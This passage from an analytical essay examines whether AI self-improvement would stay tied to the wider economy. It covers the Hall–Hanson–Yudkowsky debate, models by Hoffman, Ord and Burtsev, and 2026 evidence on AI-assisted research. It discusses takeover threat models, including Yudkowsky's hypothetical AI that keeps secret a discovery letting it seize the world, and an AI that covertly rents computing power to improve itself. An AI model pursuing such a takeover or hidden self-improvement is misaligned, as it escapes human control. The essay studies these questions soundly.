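In a separate argument about trade with people, Yudkowsky observes that comparative advantage, taken alone, implies that nobody should ever be unemployed. People are unemployed because hiring someone takes training, supervision and trust. An AI that thought far faster than a person wouldn't spend what felt like a year explaining an idea to get a slow and probably wrong answer. This is a serious problem for Hall's example of the skilled worker and Joe, which leaves out the effort of making the trade. The worker may put up with some haggling to gain half an hour a day, but once the gain is under two seconds,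 almost any effort makes the trade not worthwhile.

Hanson answers that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that turning on humans would threaten those institutions. But this is a reason to expect people to keep their property, not their jobs, so it doesn't show that people, as suppliers, would have any influence over the takeoff.

### Leads and delays

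In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) returned to the question of locality by asking why the leading country doesn't pull further and further ahead, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China could grow at about 8 per cent a year, while Australia grew at about 3 per cent, because China was importing what others had already discovered. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because genes for better brains couldn't spread between the species. A takeoff would be global if AI improvements spread like technology, and local if they stayed put like genes.

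Whether AIs trade their discoveries depends on incentives as well as barriers. A novelist earns more by selling a book to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping the only copy, and AIs might sell their discoveries for the same reason. But Yudkowsky imagines a discovery that would let its owner take over the world in five seconds. The owner would do better to keep it secret, even if a rival offered a billion dollars. Yudkowsky doesn't think this case is plausible, but uses it to argue that high enough returns on self-improvement produce a single winner however open the market was before. He leans towards a local takeoff mainly because he expects very high returns. Incompatible designs are a lesser reason, and he says he respects Hanson's argument that the incompatibility may not last.

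The report also compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which helps clarify the disagreement with Hall. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of other particles. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached the same multiplication factor on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

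Hall's argument from trade is largely that the delays matter. An AI that needs better chips has to wait for its suppliers, but one that can improve a great deal by rewriting its software or renting existing computers does not. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky imagines an AI that finds a service in almost unlimited demand and rents huge amounts of computing power. It uses half of that power to cover its costs and the other half to improve itself, whereas Hall considers 10 per cent for self-improvement generous. Yudkowsky suggests that even if ten thousand times the hardware made the AI improve only ten times as fast, the extra speed might be enough to start a runaway process. But the AI would have to start small, because one that already used a hundredth of the world's computing power couldn't find ten thousand times as much to rent.

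### Whether past growth is a guide

Yudkowsky's broadest objection to Hanson is that human brains stayed roughly the same throughout all of Hanson's growth modes, whereas a self-improving AI would keep changing. Suppose programmers ask an AI to solve what looks like an ordinary engineering problem, such as finding a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI uses the old method itself, it can install the new one and work on the next problem with a better memory.

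In "True Sources of Disagreement", he gives a simple model of what this could do to Moore's law. Let y be the logarithm of computing speed. With human researchers, y rises steadily, so speed grows exponentially. If the researchers run on the latest computers, they do e^y times as much work in a year. This gives

dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t),

where C depends on the starting point. Speed is then 1/(C − t), which becomes infinite at time C. To put it in rough steps, if the first doubling takes eighteen months, the next takes nine and the one after that four and a half, and the whole endless series is over in three years. Yudkowsky doesn't expect infinite speed. He thinks the curve would hold for as long as Moore's law would otherwise have continued.

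Hanson objects that anyone can get infinity by choosing two things that speed each other up and leaving out the rest. In a real economy, dozens of factors change together, and several feedback loops connect them. Larger populations produce more inventors, and cheaper transport allows more specialisation, including in making transport. Together, these changes usually produce steady exponential growth, with rare jumps. The model also treats research as if only thinking speed mattered. Faster chip designers would still have to wait for construction crews to build a factory and for machines to process the silicon.

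In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", Hanson compares Yudkowsky's choice between fizzling out and FOOM with a start-up's sales forecast. The founders study many models of demand, find that almost all show either very slow or very fast growth, and conclude that even a small chance of fast growth justifies the investment. Hanson thinks investors are right to be sceptical, because hardly any million-dollar ventures make billions, however many models predict it. Yudkowsky replies that a few companies, such as Microsoft and Google, do grow like that. Hanson accepts that explosions happen, but says that being able to model one is little evidence that it will happen.

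Hanson wants forecasters to use ideas they have already tested on familiar cases. Yudkowsky asked him which ideas, tested before humans existed, would have predicted what humans went on to do. Hanson conceded that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. The concession matters because the two disagree about whether AI is as large a change as the arrival of humans. If it is, a good record on smaller changes might not help, though this doesn't show that Yudkowsky's model is right.

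Muehlhauser reproduces a passage from *The Age of Em* in which Hanson gives fifteen brief reasons against a local explosion. Hanson claims, for example, that architecture has mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. One reader complained that the cited studies were weaker than Hanson's confident wording suggested, and Muehlhauser agreed.

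Hanson kept to his forecast in a later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He expected a transition lasting about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, after which the economy might double "every few months or faster". *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* asks what justifies extending the trend. It argues that to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction, one should work out the effects of the blast and of losing the city, not look for a pattern in history. Hanson does have a causal argument, since labour that firms can copy would speed up growth whatever happened in 1800 or 8000 BC. But he can't work out from that argument how much faster growth would become. He bases the doubling time on two earlier jumps, the older of which he can only estimate roughly.

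## Whether dependence on the economy slows self-improvement

Hall argues that an AI will trade, and infers that its progress will stay close to that of the economy it trades with. This doesn't follow without a further premise, because a customer can grow much faster than its suppliers if each purchase sufficiently increases its ability to earn money for the next. An AI that bought all its chips might therefore still take off in months.

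### A model with two inputs

Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, a blog post, treats the choice between trade and self-improvement mathematically. Hoffman imagines an AI that buys its hardware, H, with its earnings and writes its own software, S. Its intelligence, I, is

I = H^a × S^b,

where a and b measure how much each input helps. If a is 0.5, for example, 1 per cent more hardware raises intelligence by about 0.5 per cent. The AI does work in proportion to its intelligence and has to divide that work between earning money and improving its software.

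Let W be all the work the AI has done so far, and s the share of it that went into software. If one unit of work can either buy p units of hardware or produce q units of software, then H = p(1 − s)W and S = qsW. This gives

I = p^a × q^b × (1 − s)^a × s^b × W^(a+b).

Intelligence is highest when b/s = a/(1 − s), so the best share for software is

s = b/(a + b).

If a = b, the AI should spend half its effort on software and half on earning money for hardware. This split doesn't depend on the price of hardware or the AI's level of intelligence, which agrees with Hall's claim that an AI never reaches a point where it should stop buying. But Hoffman assumes that the AI can't make its own hardware, whereas Tyler expects a superintelligent AI to do so. The model therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Hall and Tyler.

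Hoffman says the share also stays the same if wages rise or hardware gets steadily cheaper. That is only approximately true, because the derivation holds the price fixed during each step. An AI that always put its next hour of work where it helped most would shift towards hardware as hardware got cheaper. If a = b and hardware got cheaper as fast as the software improved, the AI would spend two-thirds of its effort on earning. Hoffman's formula therefore slightly understates how attractive trade is when prices are falling.

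None of this determines how fast the AI's intelligence grows. Intelligence is also the rate at which the AI does work, so dW/dt = kW^(a+b), where k is a constant. If a + b is below 1, growth is polynomial. For instance, intelligence grows linearly when a = b = 1/4. If a + b is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's model of Moore's law. In all these cases, the AI spends half its effort on trade as long as a = b.

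In Hoffman's opening example, intelligence is the logarithm of H × S. Taking a logarithm doesn't change which split is best, so the AI still spends half its effort on hardware and half on software, but its intelligence rises only about as fast as the logarithm of time. The speed of improvement depends on how well extra hardware and software turn into extra useful work, not on comparative advantage.

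The split matters more to whether one project can pull ahead. Anyone can buy hardware, but a project can keep its software secret. Hoffman argues that if projects share or license their algorithms, anyone can assemble a leading AI whenever it is profitable, so a single winner is unlikely. If they keep their algorithms secret and b is much larger than a, most of the effort goes into private improvements, and the process begins to resemble Yudkowsky's self-improvement loop.

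### What suppliers can deliver

Hoffman's AI can buy as much hardware as it can pay for. Hall's AI has to wait for Intel. To see how much difference this makes, suppose that the hardware available to the AI grows at a fixed rate h, whatever it offers to pay, and that it therefore puts all its effort into software. If b is below 1, the growth rate of its intelligence settles at

a × h/(1 − b).

An AI in this position grows faster only if its suppliers do, which is the connection Hall needs, but it may grow at several times their rate. With a = 1/2 and b = 3/4, it grows at twice the rate h. If the hardware supply grew by a factor of 3.3 each year, the AI's intelligence would increase elevenfold. Raising b to 0.9 makes the yearly increase nearly four-hundredfold, which is hardly a soft takeoff even though the AI depends on its suppliers throughout. Once b reaches 1, the AI's growth rate no longer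 settles, and the AI can outgrow its suppliers through better software alone.

The supply of hardware is also unlikely to grow at a fixed rate, because a successful AI brings its suppliers more money and better tools. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation with all software research and 5 per cent of other research automated, the model goes to infinity within six years. Most of the growth in a curve of this kind comes near the end, so the takeoff would be less soft than its length suggests.

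Hall treats the rest of the economy as something that slows an AI's self-improvement, whereas in this model it helps drive it. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 per cent for better software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These figures are judgements, but if they are roughly right, the loops that pass through an AI's suppliers are the most likely to keep accelerating. Those loops are also slower, because they require building factories.

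### Estimates of the returns

Nobody has measured a and b for a real AI, but economists have estimated related quantities for AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine the conditions under which progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. Tom Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

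Their calculation starts with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. Efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so they take the return on research to be 1. They estimate that multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

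To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, it would be only 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent a point over the same range.

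This is good but limited evidence for Hall. If better software doesn't yet speed up research enough to sustain the rate of improvement, AI companies can keep up their pace only by getting more people and chips from outside. But the engineers' reports fall only slightly below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group, that efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, and research inputs still tripling, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and the engineers' reports would exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

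Cunningham and colleagues leave the economy out of their main calculation. In a fuller version of their model, more capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more computing power, which makes the AI more capable. Adding such feedback loops makes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration easier to meet, but the researchers haven't yet estimated how strong the loops are.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes an AI's efficiency, or how much research it does per unit of computing power, from its capability, or how many research tasks it can do. In many models of self-improvement, greater efficiency can make up for lower capability. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is false, as it seems to be, an owner can't make up for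 a mediocre AI researcher by running a million copies. Hall's arithmetic has the same weakness because it measures progress by counting researchers. The objection that copying lets an AI's owner overtake the suppliers has it too.

### How long each round takes

Even with high returns, an AI has to wait for one improvement to take effect before using it to find the next. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this wait the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He points out that equations like the one for W treat feedback as continuous, when in practice it comes in rounds. An AI can complete only finitely many rounds by any given date unless the rounds shorten fast enough for their lengths to add up to a finite total. Rounds that halve in length each time, like the doublings in Yudkowsky's model, meet this condition, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on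 don't, because their total grows without limit.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall to zero. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but developing a better way to train one takes months, and developing a successor to the lithography that prints today's most advanced chips could take decades. The quickest loops also change only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed.

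This gives Hall a better argument than comparative advantage does, since money can't make a new chip process available immediately. But progress could still be very fast. Suppose an AI's ability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current ability. After successive rounds it stands at 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million. If every round took six months, the AI would pass 3 million in two and a half years, and its ability would still be finite. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because it would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year.

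Mikhail Burtsev reaches a similar limit in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), using a reproduction number, R, borrowed from epidemiology. R is how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces, after allowing for research getting harder. If R is above 1, gains build on themselves, but a small gain can't multiply by more than R in each development cycle, however much research a lab does. With an R of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it would grow at most 2.25-fold a year.

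Burtsev also extends the model to several organisations that learn from one another. In an example with figures that are not Burtsev's, each unit of improvement at either of two labs leads to 0.7 units of further improvement at the same lab and 0.4 at the other. Neither lab could sustain acceleration alone, since 0.7 is below 1. Together they produce 1.1 units of further improvement for each unit, so progress accelerates at both. Hall would then be right that no single project can do without the others and right to doubt that one will dominate, but the exchange he relies on to slow the takeoff would accelerate it.

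### What AI companies buy

No AI has yet had to make the choices Hall described. The closest evidence comes from AI companies, where people decide what to buy and AI does a growing share of the research. This evidence can show whether self-improvement currently depends on suppliers, but not what an AI would do if it ran its own business.

So far, the companies have mostly followed Hall's advice. They buy or rent much of their computing power, and even Google, which designs its own AI chips, has other firms manufacture them. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model. Hoffman's model leaves out the need for such experiments. Its AI improves its software by thinking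 about it, while a real laboratory has to test ideas on hardware, so a shortage of chips slows software improvement as well as hardware growth.

It is uncertain how much dependence on the economy would slow self-improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that limited computing power for experiments and limited training data may slow software progress. In an earlier paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate how far research labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive. Public opposition also limits the supply of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local resistance stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An AI can't get around a planning dispute by writing better code, but it could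 move to another country, as Goertzel's does.

Hall's 10 per cent limit on reinvestment has held up less well than his advice about chips. Today's laboratories spend far more than that on improving their AI, because investors hoping for future profits pay for most of it. Hoffman allows for such borrowing. Outside money can buy hardware but not the AI's own software improvements, so a project that can borrow enough can buy all its hardware that way and devote all the AI's effort to software. If investors changed their minds, the laboratories would be much closer to the position Hall described.

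### Programming and research

Hall forecast AI secretaries and truck drivers, but programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs that AI could do well. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose figures Cunningham and colleagues quote, report that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, since a model can easily write too many. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, and a company short of chips would be unlikely to use them that way just to produce unnecessary code.

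The order in which AI learns skills matters to Hall's argument because software is the input to self-improvement that an AI doesn't have to buy. If AI had learned to drive trucks before it learned to program, it would have had to spend years earning money before it could contribute much to its own design. Instead, AI now helps write its successors while people still do most other jobs.

AI's contribution to AI research is very uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research. These agents are AI systems that carry out a programming task over many steps. Working without help, they completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed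 at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to serve finished models. OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development".

How much this speeds up research depends on the tasks that remain. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that each use half of the total computation. If AI can improve just one of them, reducing its computation to zero would only double overall efficiency. They expect such "growth spurts" to stall unless AI also learns to improve the other process. Hall made the same point about processors, memory and disks in 2009, and it seems to apply equally to researchers.

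### Is progress already accelerating?

The most striking evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures on how well the company's models do this. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for 13 models, all tested on OpenAI's own code, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The models' prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

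If AI had caused this change, it would be strong evidence that self-improvement can outpace the economy, because the supply of chips did not grow seven times as fast. But gw (2026), a LessWrong user, offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once and use computing power it could not exploit before. If so, the curve shows OpenAI catching up, with hardware bought from others, and should flatten again. A few more models should show which explanation is right.

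Other measures don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that two indexes of general capability, including the one Cunningham and colleagues use, had stayed on trend. METR's tentative explanation is that some models use longer outputs better than others. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. He still considers loss an excellent research tool, and published Anthropic's curve in response to OpenAI's.

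Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an earlier acceleration, on three of four measures, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Several things changed in those months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. A new method and more hardware are enough to explain the faster trend without self-improvement, and both then spread to rival companies.

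Burtsev's model suggests why the speed of progress is poor evidence either way. More researchers and more chips can produce rapid growth while R stays below 1, and a process whose R has just passed 1 may at first look like ordinary progress. Testing Hall's claim would require companies to publish how much each model speeds up work on the next and how long that work takes. Pachocki (2026) says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that releasing even the loss figures took some thought, because they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.
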